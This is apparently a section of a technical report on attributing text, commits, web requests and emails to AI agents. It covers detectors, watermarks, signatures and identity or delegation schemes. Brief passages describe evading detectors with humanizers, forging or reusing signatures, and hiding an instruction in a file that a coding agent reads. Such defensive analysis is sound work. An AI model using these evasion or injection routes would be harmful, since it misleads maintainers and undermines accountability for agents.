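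Performance also shifts from month to month. A detector trained on commits from June 2025 ranked Copilot's commits with an AUC of 0.83 in July 2025 and 0.61 in May 2026. Its AUC was back up to 0.78 by August 2026 without retraining. Horikawa and colleagues suggest that Copilot's templates explain the dip. In February 2026, 26.3% of its commits had "Initial plan" in the message. By April only 8.8% did, though the share later recovered.

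For Claude Code, the same frozen detector's precision rose from 2.8% to 32.0%, although it ranked commits no better than before. Precision rose because Claude Code's share of the test commits grew from 0.3% to 10.8%, which made any given flag more likely to be correct. The detector never found more than 9.1% of Claude Code's commits in any month, so counting its flags to measure the spread of agents would have missed most of the growth.

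### Detectors for prose

Blog posts, long emails and pull-request descriptions give a detector more text to analyze. Pangram, a widely used commercial detector, is a neural network trained to classify text by origin. *Pangram 3.1* (Emi, Thai et al., 2026) describes a version that splits a document into windows and scores each one. To reduce false accusations, Pangram's developers run the model on large collections of text, add the human writing it wrongly flags to the training data, and retrain it. GPTZero, a competitor, relies on how improbable the word choices are according to a language model, and how much that improbability varies through the text.

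The research group Epoch AI tested the versions available in June 2026 on passages of about 500 words. The human passages came from 99 authors and dated from before 2022. Three AI models wrote the others, either from a simple prompt or after reading five passages by an author whose style they had to imitate.

| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages wrongly flagged | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 |
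| AI passages missed, simple prompt | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 | 1 of 297 |
| AI passages missed, imitated style | 30 of 297 | 32 of 297 | 53 of 297 |

Pangram made no false accusations in 495 texts, but its true false accusation rate could plausibly be up to about 0.6%. Even at that rate, a flag would multiply the odds that AI wrote the text by about 165, for text from a simple prompt. If 5.9% of the texts came from AI, as with the commits, a flag would be right about 91% of the time. A flag on 500 words of ordinary prose is therefore far stronger evidence than a flag on a commit.

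A detector's error rate can change sharply on a different kind of text. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from before 2022, and it flagged 2 as AI-generated. They also used a free model from the same company, with its English threshold set so that it wrongly flagged 1% of human text in a benchmark. It flagged 4.5% of real English pages from before 2022 and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. The false alarms clustered within websites, which suggests that the model was reacting to page templates. An agent's newsletter or a project's release notes may well use templates too. Pangram gave the team free credits but did not direct the research.

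Pangram claims one mistake per 24,000 documents for version 4, according to The Decoder (2026). General-purpose models now perform about as well. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models a single document and asked who had written it. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human documents, and Pangram 4.1 flagged none. One member of the team works for Pangram, so this is not an independent test of its product. Still, a maintainer with access to a leading model can use it instead of a specialised detector to assess whether an AI wrote a long text.

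Prose detectors can miss text from new models, just as commit detectors miss commits from new agents. When Pangram released version 3.3 in May 2026, it acknowledged that the previous version had labeled some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human. Until a vendor retrains its detector, a "human" verdict on a recent text is less reliable than the published error rates imply.

Even a correct flag establishes only machine origin. The detector would give the same result if M. Kade had pasted in a chatbot's answer.

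### Posts, commit messages and short emails

Much of what agents write in public is too short for these tools. Masrour, a founding engineer at Pangram, says the company requires at least 50 words because its model needs context. For instance, "delve" is common in AI text, but people use it too, and a few surrounding words aren't enough to tell who wrote it. In the commits that Horikawa and colleagues collected, the median message had 9 words for humans, 14 for Copilot and 65 for Claude Code, so only the typical Claude Code message is long enough to submit. One-line emails such as "Thanks, fixed in the next release" are also too short.

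Lowering the minimum text length produces more false positives at a fixed threshold, because scores for human writing vary more in shorter passages. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) shows that a threshold chosen for 1% false positives on passages of 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) can give a very different rate at 20 tokens. It proposes that detectors return "not enough text" when they have too little statistical power at a given length.

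In experiments, detectors were less reliable on short text. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) found that the human texts one detector wrongly flagged were most often 34 words long, and the AI texts it missed were most often 14 words long. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) reports that the best detector's AUC rose by about 7.5% as the length of Reddit and Telegram messages increased from 50 characters to more than 150.

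Some detectors give no useful evidence on social media. *CrisisFake* (2026) tested detectors on posts about disasters. OSM-Det flagged 39.0% of the AI posts and 37.8% of the human ones, so a flag multiplies the odds that a post is AI-written by only 1.03. A Llama model acting as judge flagged 13.3% of the AI posts and 19.2% of the human ones, so its flag was slightly better evidence of a human author. These results don't show how Pangram would do on the same posts, but they are a reason to ask for a test on similar material before relying on any detector to classify a tweet.

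An investigator could join an account's short posts into one longer text, but the verdict would then apply to the collection as a whole. If M. Kade writes some of the posts and an agent writes the rest, the verdict won't show who wrote which.

### Naming the model

Identifying which model wrote a text is harder than detecting that a model wrote it. Desai and colleagues generated stories, news articles and opinion pieces with 34 models from 11 companies, then asked leading models to name the source without giving them a list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It described recognisable habits for each: GPT's news articles leave out the comma before the last "and" in a list, Claude's put spaces around dashes, and Gemini mixes curly and straight quotation marks.

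For the eight other companies, the best result was 35%, from Claude Fable 5.2. Exact versions were almost impossible to identify if they were new. Fable 5.2 identified the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026, because it usually named an older model from the same company. An investigator might therefore be able to use the fingerprint to identify the company, but seldom the exact model.

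Writing style can also point to the wrong company. Kimi K3 is made by the Chinese company Moonshot, but the three strongest models in the test attributed at least 89% of its texts to Claude. Desai and colleagues think the likely cause is distillation, in which one company trains its model on the outputs of another's. If an agent running on Kimi K3 sent the maintainer an abusive email, the style would point to Anthropic, but Anthropic's logs would contain no trace of the email.

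The same method sometimes identifies a person, which could be evidence that no agent wrote a text. Fable 5.2 named the account behind 69% of recent comments by very active Reddit users. But recognition depends on how much of someone's writing was probably in the model's training data. Opus 5.5 identified none of the accounts that were posting in a forum for the first time. A three-week-old account like mkade-dev would probably look the same whether a person or an agent ran it.

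### Watermarks

A vendor can also add a fingerprint on purpose. A language model writes one token at a time, calculating a probability for every possible next token and then drawing one. In a scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, the vendor's software uses the preceding token and a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, then slightly raises the probability of the green ones before the draw. The division changes at every step, so "bug" may be green in one sentence and red in the next, and a reader doesn't notice the same words being favoured throughout. Google reported in 2024 that it had put a related system, SynthID-Text, into its Gemini chatbot.

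To test a text, somebody with the key repeats the division at each position and counts the green tokens. Suppose half of the vocabulary is green each time. A person who doesn't know the key will use green tokens about half the time. For a text of T tokens, G of them green, the test calculates how many standard deviations the count lies above that expectation:

z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

If 140 of 200 tokens are green, z is about 5.7, and a count that high would occur by chance less than once in ten million times. If 14 of the 20 tokens in a short commit message are green, the proportion is the same, but a count at least that high would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Code is even harder to watermark because the language's grammar often allows only one sensible next token, and the software can't favour a green alternative without breaking the program.

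If a vendor uses the same watermark key for all customers, a positive test shows that the text came from that vendor's model, but not which customer requested it, because M. Kade's text and a stranger's carry the same mark. Model fingerprints have the same limit. An operator's instructions can give an agent an unusual style, but another customer could write the same instructions.

If each account had its own key, the vendor could search for the account whose key matches a text. But each extra key adds another chance of a false match. With a million accounts and a threshold of z = 4, about 30 wrong accounts would match any given text by chance. Raising the threshold to about 5.6 reduces the expected number to 0.01. If 70% of the tokens are green, the vendor would then need about 200 tokens instead of 100.

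Even a correct watermark match identifies only an account, as does a search of the vendor's logs. The maintainer also depends on the vendor to run the test, because publishing the keys would let others forge the watermark. If M. Kade runs an open-weight model on his own computer, he controls the software that samples the tokens and can leave the watermark out.

### Editing, shared authorship and imitation

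Light AI editing can cause detectors to flag human writing as machine-made. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Pangram flagged none of the original scientific abstracts from 2013 to 2015. After a language model lightly edited abstracts from those years, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. A maintainer who writes in a second language and asks an agent to correct the grammar could therefore be flagged just like someone whose agent wrote everything.

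Some disagreements between detectors are about how much AI editing makes a text count as AI-written. Desai and colleagues count any human text that has passed through a model as AI prose, even in a benchmark where the lightest edit changes about 2% of the words. Pangram applies its "AI-assisted" label only once the editing passes a threshold. Pangram and GPTZero can also return "mixed". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested both detectors on essays written before ChatGPT and found very few false positives under the "AI" label. Counting "mixed" as AI use and relaxing the confidence requirement raised GPTZero's false-positive rate tenfold.

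A detector's score doesn't reliably measure how much of a text the model contributed. Visokay and colleagues tested detectors on 258 texts that people had written together with language models. Pangram's free model flagged 94% of them, and Binoculars, a free detector based on word probabilities, flagged 34%. The same problem arises with commits. If M. Kade fixes an agent's code and squashes both contributions into one commit, neither "human-written" nor "agent-written" describes the commit correctly.

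People can also disguise AI text deliberately. In Epoch AI's test, 10% to 18% of AI passages that imitated an author's style escaped detection, as did 24% to 29% for scientific writing. This mainly weakens a "human" verdict rather than a flag, because imitation doesn't cause the detector to flag more human writing. Commercial "humanizers" rewrite AI text to avoid detection. The Decoder reports Pangram's claim that version 4 still catches 98.83% of AI text across 13 of them. But in the study of scientific abstracts, more than 96% of AI rewrites escaped detection after humanizing. The two results come from different texts. A user can also try one tool after another until the text passes a detector.

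Commits take even less effort to disguise. Ghaleb notes that an operator can instruct the agent in CLAUDE.md to use a plain, human-like style. Rewording also weakens a watermark. If somebody replaces half the 200 tokens in the earlier example, the expected green count falls from 140 to at most 120, and z falls from 5.7 to at most 2.8.

A person can also imitate an agent to frame it. To blame Copilot, they can open a pull request with a commit called "Initial plan" and copy the layout of Copilot's descriptions. To fake a watermark, they could ask the watermarked model for a paragraph and publish it from M. Kade's account. The test would correctly identify the vendor's model as the source of the text, even though M. Kade's agent never produced it.

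## Digital signatures on commits, web requests and emails

A digital signature is much harder to fake than a label, a writing style or the layout of Copilot's pull requests, because producing a valid one requires access to the private key. Its value for attribution depends on which bytes it covers and on who or what could use the key, and both differ between commits, web requests and emails.

### Signed commits and the "Verified" badge

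When M. Kade signs the leap-year commit, Git stores the signature inside the commit. The signature covers everything else in the commit, including the message and the dates.

GitHub accepts GPG, SSH and S/MIME keys. M. Kade can generate a GPG or SSH key himself and add the public half to his account. An S/MIME key comes with a certificate from an organisation, and GitHub checks the certificate against the list of authorities that Mozilla's browsers trust. A stranger can also check a signature without GitHub. The tutorial *Signed commits* explains how to list a person's email address and public SSH key in a file of allowed signers, which Git uses to check commits. But the stranger still has to get the right public key, usually from GitHub or M. Kade.

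A commit signature verifies only the committer's identity, not the author's, according to the documentation of GitLab, another code host. On GitHub, M. Kade could enter somebody else as the author, sign with his own key and get a "Verified" badge under the default settings. The page would show both names, and a reader who opened the badge would see whose key it was. If the named author had turned on the "vigilant mode" setting, GitHub would show "Partially verified" instead, because the signature doesn't guarantee the author's consent.

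GitHub also uses its own key to sign commits that people make in its web interface. If M. Kade makes a commit there and ends the message with "Co-authored-by: Claude", GitHub's signature covers that line, although GitHub never checked whether it was true.

Merging can also remove a genuine signature. When a maintainer chooses "rebase and merge", GitHub rewrites the contributor's commits and adds them to the main branch unsigned, because it doesn't have the contributor's private key. An unsigned commit in a project's history may therefore have had a valid signature when the contributor submitted it.

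### Which agents sign, and with whose key

GitHub has signed commits by bots by default since 2019 (Hutchings, 2019), but Copilot's agent was an exception until April 2026. The agent now signs every commit, so it can work in repositories that require signatures, which it previously could not do (GitHub, *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits*). Copilot appears as the author and the person who started the task as co-author, with a link to the session log (GitHub, *Managing agent sessions*).

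GitHub owns the key and signs with it on the agent's behalf, as the cloud company Tenki explains. GitHub also runs the agent and displays the badge. A user can't copy the key, but the maintainer has to trust GitHub to sign only what its agent submits.

In 2025, genuine Copilot commits were unsigned, so a missing signature didn't help identify a forgery. *GitHub Copilot and Signed Commits* demonstrated this with a forged Copilot commit. An unsigned commit in Copilot's name still isn't necessarily a forgery, because it may date from before April 2026 or have lost its signature in a rebase.

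GitHub can also sign commits from other companies' agents. Devsy's *sign_commit* (2026), a small open-source program, logs in to GitHub as an app and sends it the proposed change. GitHub creates the commit, signs it and names the app's bot account as the author. It does this only if the request contains no custom author, committer or signature information, so the author field in these commits is GitHub's own record of which app logged in. The app never has the signing key, but anyone who copied its login credential could get GitHub to sign commits under the app's name.

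Practice varies between agents:

- Claude's integration with GitHub leaves commits unsigned by default, according to Anthropic. Users can switch on signing by GitHub or supply an SSH key of their own. GitHub's method is simpler but doesn't allow complex operations such as rebasing.
- Cursor's cloud agents sign all commits in new runs, as Cursor's Robinson announced on the company's forum.
- OpenAI's Codex Web left an empty branch in repositories that require signatures, according to a user's report, *Codex Web creates empty branches in repositories with required signed commits*. The user had set up signing, and the agent had made a commit, but the commit never reached GitHub.

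A separate key for every agent would be more useful for attribution. *Co-authored-by is a lie* describes a setup in which the developer has one key for himself and one for each of three agents, and a script picks the active agent's key when signing. A signature can then distinguish his Claude agent from his Codex agent. Copilot's badge can't distinguish one customer's agent from another's, although the co-author line helps. But with the developer's keys, an outsider has to trust him about which key belongs to which agent, and anyone who can run the script can sign as any of the agents.

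### A proposal to name the person, the bot and the model

*Identity-Attributed Git Commits via Tier-Structured Trailers* (Morrison, 2026) proposes a common format for this information. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Morrison is the sole author, no working group has adopted the draft, and it expires in February 2027 unless renewed. It defines three trailers for the end of a commit message.

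| Trailer | Whom or what it names | Key |
|---|---|---|
| Acted-By | A person or organisation | Its own key, which signs the commit |
| Executed-By | A bot acting on that party's behalf | A key with limited authority |
| Drafted-With | An AI model or tool | None |

M. Kade's software signs the tree hash, Git's 20- or 32-byte identifier for the complete set of files, with Ed25519, a widely used signature algorithm. It puts the signature in a fourth trailer and the name of the key in a fifth. To check the commit, a stranger's software looks up the public key in the domain name system (DNS), which also translates website names into network addresses. It then recomputes the tree hash and tests the signature. Neither signing nor checking requires an account on a particular code host. The software should report the commit as "verified" if the signature is valid, "claimed" if there is a name but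 no usable signature, and "anonymous" if there is no name.

Morrison chose the tree hash so that signatures would survive rebasing, which replays a commit's change on top of a different version of the project. Rebasing breaks ordinary Git signatures because it gives the commit a new parent. The tree hash stays the same after a rebase only in special cases, although the draft describes it as stable across rebases.

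Git computes the tree hash from the names and hashes of all files and folders at the top level of the project, and it computes each folder's hash from its contents in the same way. A change to any file therefore changes the tree hash. Suppose the maintainer corrects a typo in the README while the leap-year fix is waiting for review. After a rebase, M. Kade's commit contains his fix and the corrected README. His eleven lines are the same, but the tree hash is different, so the signature fails. People usually rebase because the main branch has new commits, so the signature fails in the most common case.

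The tree hash stays the same when somebody rewrites the message, changes the author or replays the commit on a parent with identical files. If the main branch hasn't moved, a squashed commit also has the same files and tree hash as the last commit on the contributor's branch, so that commit's signature still matches. Signatures on earlier commits usually don't, because their files lacked the later changes. The draft lets a squashed commit list every contributor under Acted-By, but usually only the last contributor would have a valid signature.

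The same property lets an attacker reuse a signature. Git permits commits that change no files, so an attacker who can write to the repository could add one after M. Kade's commit, copy his trailers and write "Security review passed" as the message. Both commits contain identical files, so the check would return "verified" with M. Kade's name.

A rollback would be more dangerous. Suppose M. Kade signed a commit in March and the project fixed a security hole in June. The attacker restores all the files from March in a new commit and attaches the March signature. The signature is valid, although M. Kade never agreed to undo the fix. An ordinary Git signature would fail verification in both examples because it also covers the commit message, the parent and the dates.

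Morrison acknowledges that the signature can't distinguish commits with the same files but different histories, and considers this acceptable because the content and the author are the same. But in the rollback the author is different, and the harm comes from restoring old content. The draft has an optional trailer, Identity-Anchor, that is meant to tie the signature to one commit ID through a public log, but it leaves the log's design to a future document. If the ID is that of the commit containing the trailer, the scheme is also circular, because Git computes the ID from the message, including its trailers.

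A signature that covers only the change would survive ordinary rebasing, but an attacker could reuse it on any version of the project where the same change applies. Covering more of the commit makes the signature harder to misuse but also makes it break more often.

The tree hash also leaves out the commit message, which names the bot and the model, so somebody could change the model's name in Drafted-With without affecting the signature. The draft warns that a valid signature doesn't show that a named bot or model took part, or that the signer wrote or reviewed the code. Although the draft gives bots limited keys, it defines signature trailers only for the party in Acted-By. It therefore helps most with operator responsibility, and its signatures don't verify claims about agents and models.

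### Signed web requests

An agent that publishes a post sends the website an HTTP request. The request has a method (GET to read a page, usually POST to submit something), an address, some headers and a body, which contains the text of the post. HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard from 2024, lets the sender sign selected parts of the request. An IETF working group is adapting it to bots and agents under the name Web Bot Auth. Its September 2026 draft, by Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, works as follows:

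1. The agent's provider creates a key pair and publishes the public key in a directory on its own website.
2. For each request, the agent's software adds three headers. One gives the address of the directory. Another lists the signed parts, the key and the times at which the signature begins and expires. The last contains the signature.
3. The receiving site fetches the directory, or uses a saved copy, and checks the signature against the key.

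A valid signature shows that a holder of a key in that directory signed the listed parts of the request, but not who operates the agent or whether anyone authorised the request. A site has to look up the key and the directory's address as a pair. If it looked up the key alone, an attacker could sign with a key the site had already stored, name OpenAI's directory as the source and have the request attributed to OpenAI.

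AI agents have only recently begun signing their web requests. Of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent did so. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now reduces CAPTCHAs with Web Bot Auth (Preview)* (2025) introduced signing as a preview feature in Amazon's browser for agents. Some Google agents were starting to use the Web Bot Auth protocol in May 2026, according to Google's *Changelog*. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* still describes this use as experimental, notes that only some requests from Google-Agent are signed, and advises sites to keep checking network addresses as well. The security company CHEQ reports that Shopify also signs requests and gives authenticated agents higher rate limits.

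Many sites don't check signatures themselves. Companies such as Cloudflare, Akamai and HUMAN Security, which filter traffic before it reaches a site, can do it for them. A site without such a service can still check Google's signatures by following Google's published steps.

The signature usually identifies a product. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* lists one key directory, on chatgpt.com, and notes that end users can control the agent. If M. Kade and a stranger both use ChatGPT agent, their requests point to the same directory. The draft recommends separate keys and directories for agents that a provider wants to tell apart, but it advises against keys that identify individual people, for privacy reasons.

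An unsigned request is no evidence of whether an agent sent it. It could come from a person, an agent whose provider doesn't sign requests, or Google, which leaves some of its requests unsigned.

### Why a signed request leaves no proof on the post

Suppose M. Kade asks ChatGPT agent to post a comment on the date library's discussion page. The site checks the signed request and saves the comment. When a reader opens the page, the site sends the text in a new response, without the agent's signature. The site could label the comment as coming from ChatGPT agent, but the reader would have to trust the site. If a filtering company checked the signature and passed on only the result, the site may have no copy of the signature.

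Saving the headers wouldn't be enough. The draft only requires a signature to cover the site's name and the address of the key directory. A signature that covers only these is valid for any page and any text sent to that site until it expires, and the recommended limit is 24 hours. A dishonest site could copy the signature from an agent's request to read a page and attach it to a comment the agent never sent.

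To connect the signature to the comment, the agent has to add a header with a hash of the body and sign that header. Meunier and Major leave this optional because most automated requests only read pages and have no body. The agent should also sign the method and the address, so that nobody can present the text as a submission to a different page. The site would then have to publish the exact body, the signed headers and the public key, which the provider may since have removed from its directory. Even then, a reader would need evidence that the key had once been the provider's.

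A post can also pass through more than one signer. In the draft's example, Alice's agent uses a remote browser run by another company. The agent and the browser both sign the request, and the browser's signature covers the agent's. This shows that the browser forwarded a request with the agent's signature, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it. The draft leaves delegation to other documents.

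### Signed emails

Email signatures last longer because they travel with the message. Suppose M. Kade's agent writes to the maintainer from kade@kadetools.example. Under DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), the domain's mail server hashes the body and signs the hash together with selected headers, always including the From line. It adds the signature in a header that also names the signing domain. The maintainer's mail server looks up the domain's public key in DNS and checks the signature.

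DKIM alone allows the signing domain to differ from the one in the From line. A scammer could sign with scam.example and still write kadetools.example as the sender. A second procedure, DMARC, catches this. A message passes if the domain in the From line matches either the domain that signed it or a domain that lists the sending server as permitted. Through a published policy, the owner of the From line's domain asks receiving servers to deliver, quarantine or reject messages that fail.

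A pass authenticates the domain, but not the agent or person who wrote the message. M. Kade's server signs everything it sends, whether he typed it, his agent composed it or a colleague used his account. On a shared domain such as gmail.com, Google signs every user's mail. A pass doesn't verify the part of the address before the @ sign, so it's up to the mail provider to stop one user from writing as another. DKIM has an optional "agent or user identifier" field, but the signing domain's operator chooses its value, and only the operator knows what it means.

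An organisation can make the signature more specific by giving an agent its own subdomain, such as agent.kadetools.example, with a separate key and mail server. The signature then distinguishes the agent's email from the staff's, as long as no person can send through that server.

The maintainer can save the complete email and hand it to an investigator, who can check the DKIM signature for as long as the public key remains in DNS. A mailing list that adds a footer changes the body and breaks the signature, so a failed check doesn't prove forgery. An email can also pass the check without the agent having chosen its recipient, because DKIM doesn't cover the delivery address that mail servers use, which can differ from the To line. M. Kade's enemy could receive one email from the agent and send exact copies to thousands of people, all with valid signatures.

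### A valid signature on an act the agent did not choose

Suppose M. Kade gives his agent its own SSH key and registers the key with the mkade-dev account. Over several weeks, the maintainer accepts six fixes signed with this key, each marked "Verified". A seventh commit with the same badge removes a check on user input and opens a security hole. M. Kade insists that his agent didn't write it.

He may be right, because a thief could have copied the key and made equally valid signatures with it. *GitHub Commit Autopsy* points out that anyone can set the dates in a commit to any value, so they don't help. But GitHub separately records when it first verified a signature. If M. Kade can show that the theft happened on 10 May, the thief can't have signed anything that GitHub verified before then. For commits verified later, the signature doesn't show whether the thief or the agent made it.

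GitHub keeps the verified badge on a commit even after the owner revokes the key that signed it. For stolen keys, Morrison's draft instead recommends a warning that any commit signed with the key is suspect. Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke a key. The provider can remove a stolen key from its directory, but each site keeps accepting the key until the site's saved copy expires, which takes up to a day in the Web Bot Auth draft's example.

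M. Kade could have made the key harder to copy. The password manager 1Password can sign commits without the private key leaving it. But a malicious program on the agent's machine might still be able to request signatures. Gitsign, a tool that Morrison describes, replaces long-lived keys with short-lived certificates and records them in a public log. A thief would then have to steal the login used to obtain the certificates, or act before one expires.

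M. Kade may have made the seventh commit himself in a terminal on the agent's machine, without anyone stealing anything. Git can sign every commit automatically. GitHub does this in Codespaces, its online development environment, once a user enables the feature. If the agent's machine signs commits this way, M. Kade's commit would get the agent's signature without any extra step. This could also happen by accident if he fixed something by hand and forgot which key the machine used.

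With Copilot, M. Kade couldn't sign a commit by hand because GitHub holds the signing key. But he could tell the agent to remove the check, and GitHub would sign the resulting commit. A stranger might do the same by hiding an instruction in a file that the agent reads.

Conversely, an agent's work sometimes carries a person's signature, and rules that require signatures can encourage this. In *Add GPG signing support for Vercel Agent code review commits*, a user of Vercel's code-review agent explains that the agent's commits are unsigned, so the team has to copy its suggestions by hand and commit them locally. *git-sign* (mazen160, 2026) is a tool that re-signs an agent's commits with a person's key. Such a signature may accurately record a person's approval, but an outsider would be wrong to read it as proof of human authorship.

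A valid signature alone establishes none of the five attribution claims, but it can support three of them when the maintainer also has evidence about the key.

| Claim | Does a signature support it? | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Machine origin | Yes, with further evidence | Only software could use the key, and no person supplied the content |
| Model origin | No | A record of the model calls |
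| Deployment origin | Yes, with further evidence | Only this deployment could use the key at the time |
| Operator responsibility | Yes, with further evidence | Who set up the deployment, and that nobody else was using its key |
| Autonomy | No | A record of the instructions the agent received |

The maintainer can act on the seventh commit without settling who wrote it. The key is no longer safe to trust, whether a thief, M. Kade or the agent signed the commit. The maintainer can reject new commits signed with that key and re-examine the six earlier fixes, because a badge from before the theft doesn't show that the code is sound.

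## Identity schemes that tie an agent to a responsible person

The six fixes signed with mkade-dev's key come from one source, as long as nobody has copied the key. But the maintainer can't learn from the key who M. Kade is or how to reach him, and Kade could generate a new key in a second and start again under another name. An identity scheme links the key to a person responsible for the agent.

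Chan and colleagues call tying an agent to a responsible person or company "identity binding" and divide it into two steps. Somebody authenticates the person or company, for instance by checking a passport or a company register, and then links that identity to an agent or its actions. Lending an agent one's own password undoes the link, because the platform can still authenticate the person but can't tell their acts from the agent's. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warned in August 2026 that this has become common. NIST's *Back to the Future* recommends giving every agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates it.

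### Attribution as shared infrastructure

Chan and colleagues argued in January 2025 that attribution needs infrastructure, meaning technical systems and shared protocols outside the agents themselves. They compare this to road traffic, which needs trained drivers but also traffic lights, and licence plates that connect cars with their drivers. A developer can train an agent to behave well, but a maintainer who receives a stranger's commit can't inspect that training. Accepting the agent's work would be less risky if the maintainer could find a responsible person when something went wrong. Linking the agent to that person would also discourage misuse, and it would help courts apply existing law by providing evidence that the agent made an agreement on that person's behalf.

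Besides identity binding, the proposal includes certificates and agent IDs. A certificate is a checkable claim about one agent instance, such as which tools it can use or how much autonomy its operator has given it. An agent ID uniquely identifies the instance and links to its certificates and to the person or company behind it. If M. Kade's agent started five sub-agents that posted on three platforms, their IDs could connect all the posts to Kade's agent. Network addresses can't do this reliably, because they change and several users may share one.

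Someone also has to run a registry where strangers can look up an identifier. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose an independent legal registry that ties each AI system to one or more identified legal persons. They argue that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible or whether the authority was validly granted. For example, an employee with no authority to make commitments for a company might connect an agent to the company's accounts. The agent would pass every technical check, but the company could still dispute its responsibility.

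Chan and colleagues acknowledge that agent IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them. The usefulness of a certificate also depends on how carefully the issuer checks the claims in it. TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often skipped the checks it said it made. Chan and colleagues cite a 2009 study in which sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. A dishonest site has more to gain from a cheap certificate than an honest one does, and the same could be true of agents.

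### Identifiers without a central issuer

A decentralised identifier (DID) needs no issuer because its owner creates it from a public key, as Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*. The identifier leads to a document listing the owner's public keys and contact points, and the owner proves control with a signature. Ramil and colleagues consider this a good fit for agents, which people can copy and retire very quickly across platforms that share no registrar.

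But M. Kade could easily create a thousand DIDs, and none of them would identify him. A verifiable credential, which is a claim about the DID signed by somebody else, can provide that link. For example, his employer could sign a statement that it operates the agent with a certain DID. The maintainer would check the employer's signature and consult a public registry, often a blockchain, to see whether the employer had withdrawn the statement. The maintainer still relies on an issuer, but can choose which issuers to believe.

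Ramil and colleagues add a fingerprint of the model, a record of the agent's behaviour, and a credential with which a person temporarily delegates authority to the agent. They want to catch operators who build a reputation with one model and then secretly switch to another. Their scheme doesn't require trusted hardware that could prove which model was running, so it has to infer a switch from a change in behaviour and could miss a replacement that behaves much like the original.

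In a public comment to NIST, astral100 (2026) cites the AT Protocol, the system behind the social network Bluesky, as a working example of agent identity on an open network. Each account has a decentralized identifier (DID) that stays the same when the account moves to a different hosting provider. A reader can therefore follow an agent's account across providers, but the DID alone doesn't reveal who operates the agent.

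### From M. Kade to a pull request

Most agents get their authority through OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. The program receives a piece of data called a token and presents it with each request. Suppose M. Kade's main agent, kade-lead, starts a sub-agent called kade-fix to correct the leap-year bug, and the platform accepts tokens that record this delegation.

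1. M. Kade logs in to an authorisation server and allows kade-lead to open pull requests on the date library until 4 pm. The server checks his login and the agent's credentials, then issues a token.
2. kade-lead asks the server to exchange this token for one that kade-fix can use. The server checks the old token and whether kade-fix may act for M. Kade.
3. kade-fix submits the pull request with the new token. The platform checks the server's signature on the token, the expiry time, and whether the token permits this action on this platform.
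4. The platform publishes the pull request under whatever name it chooses to display.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) explains that OAuth's token-exchange standard can record the chain in nested "act" entries, short for actor. In simplified form, the token that kade-fix presents looks like this:

```
{
  "sub": "M. Kade",
  "scope": "open pull requests on the date library",
  "exp": "4 pm",
  "act": { "sub": "kade-fix",
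           "act": { "sub": "kade-lead" } }
}
```

The first line identifies the person for whom the agents act. The outer "act" entry identifies the agent now using the token, and the inner one identifies the agent that delegated to it. Under the standard, a service bases access decisions on the current actor and treats earlier actors as information only. The entry for kade-lead is mainly useful for later investigations.

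| Party | What it can check | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| M. Kade | The permissions he is granting | That the agents will use them as he intends |
| Authorisation server | His login and both agents' credentials | That the account holder's stated name is real, unless somebody has verified it |
| kade-lead | That it is delegating to kade-fix | That kade-fix will do the task properly |
| kade-fix | That its token covers the task | That the instructions reflect what M. Kade wanted |
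| Platform | The token's signature, expiry, permissions and current actor | The server's record of who delegated to whom |
| Maintainer | Whatever the platform displays | Everything else |

*Overlaying Governance* (2026) recommends checking every action against both the agent's own identity and the authority it has inherited. At 4:05 pm, kade-fix can still prove that it is kade-fix, but it no longer has permission to act for M. Kade. The opposite problem occurs if a thief copies a token before it expires. NIST points out that an ordinary token works for anyone who holds it. The platform would therefore record the thief's act as kade-fix's. An OAuth extension ties a token to a private key, so the thief would also need the key.

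A record of delegation doesn't limit what each agent can do. *Bounded Agents* argues that authority should narrow with each delegation, but the token-exchange mechanism doesn't calculate or enforce the reduction. If M. Kade gave kade-lead access to all his repositories, kade-fix could inherit that access for an eleven-line fix. The record would be accurate, but kade-fix could change a project that M. Kade never meant it to touch.

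Chains can also break in the middle. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a formal result in which one unverifiable agent undermines the verification of every agent after it. Suppose kade-lead consults an anonymous agent on another service, and that agent starts two more. Those two may have valid keys, but nobody can verify whom they are acting for.

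One agent may also serve several people. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a system that can withdraw one delegation and leave the others in place. If M. Kade and a colleague share a testing agent, M. Kade can cancel his permission without cutting off the colleague. For attribution, the agent's later commits would then need to record whose permission it was using. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, by South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, lists agents that act for several users among the problems still to be solved.

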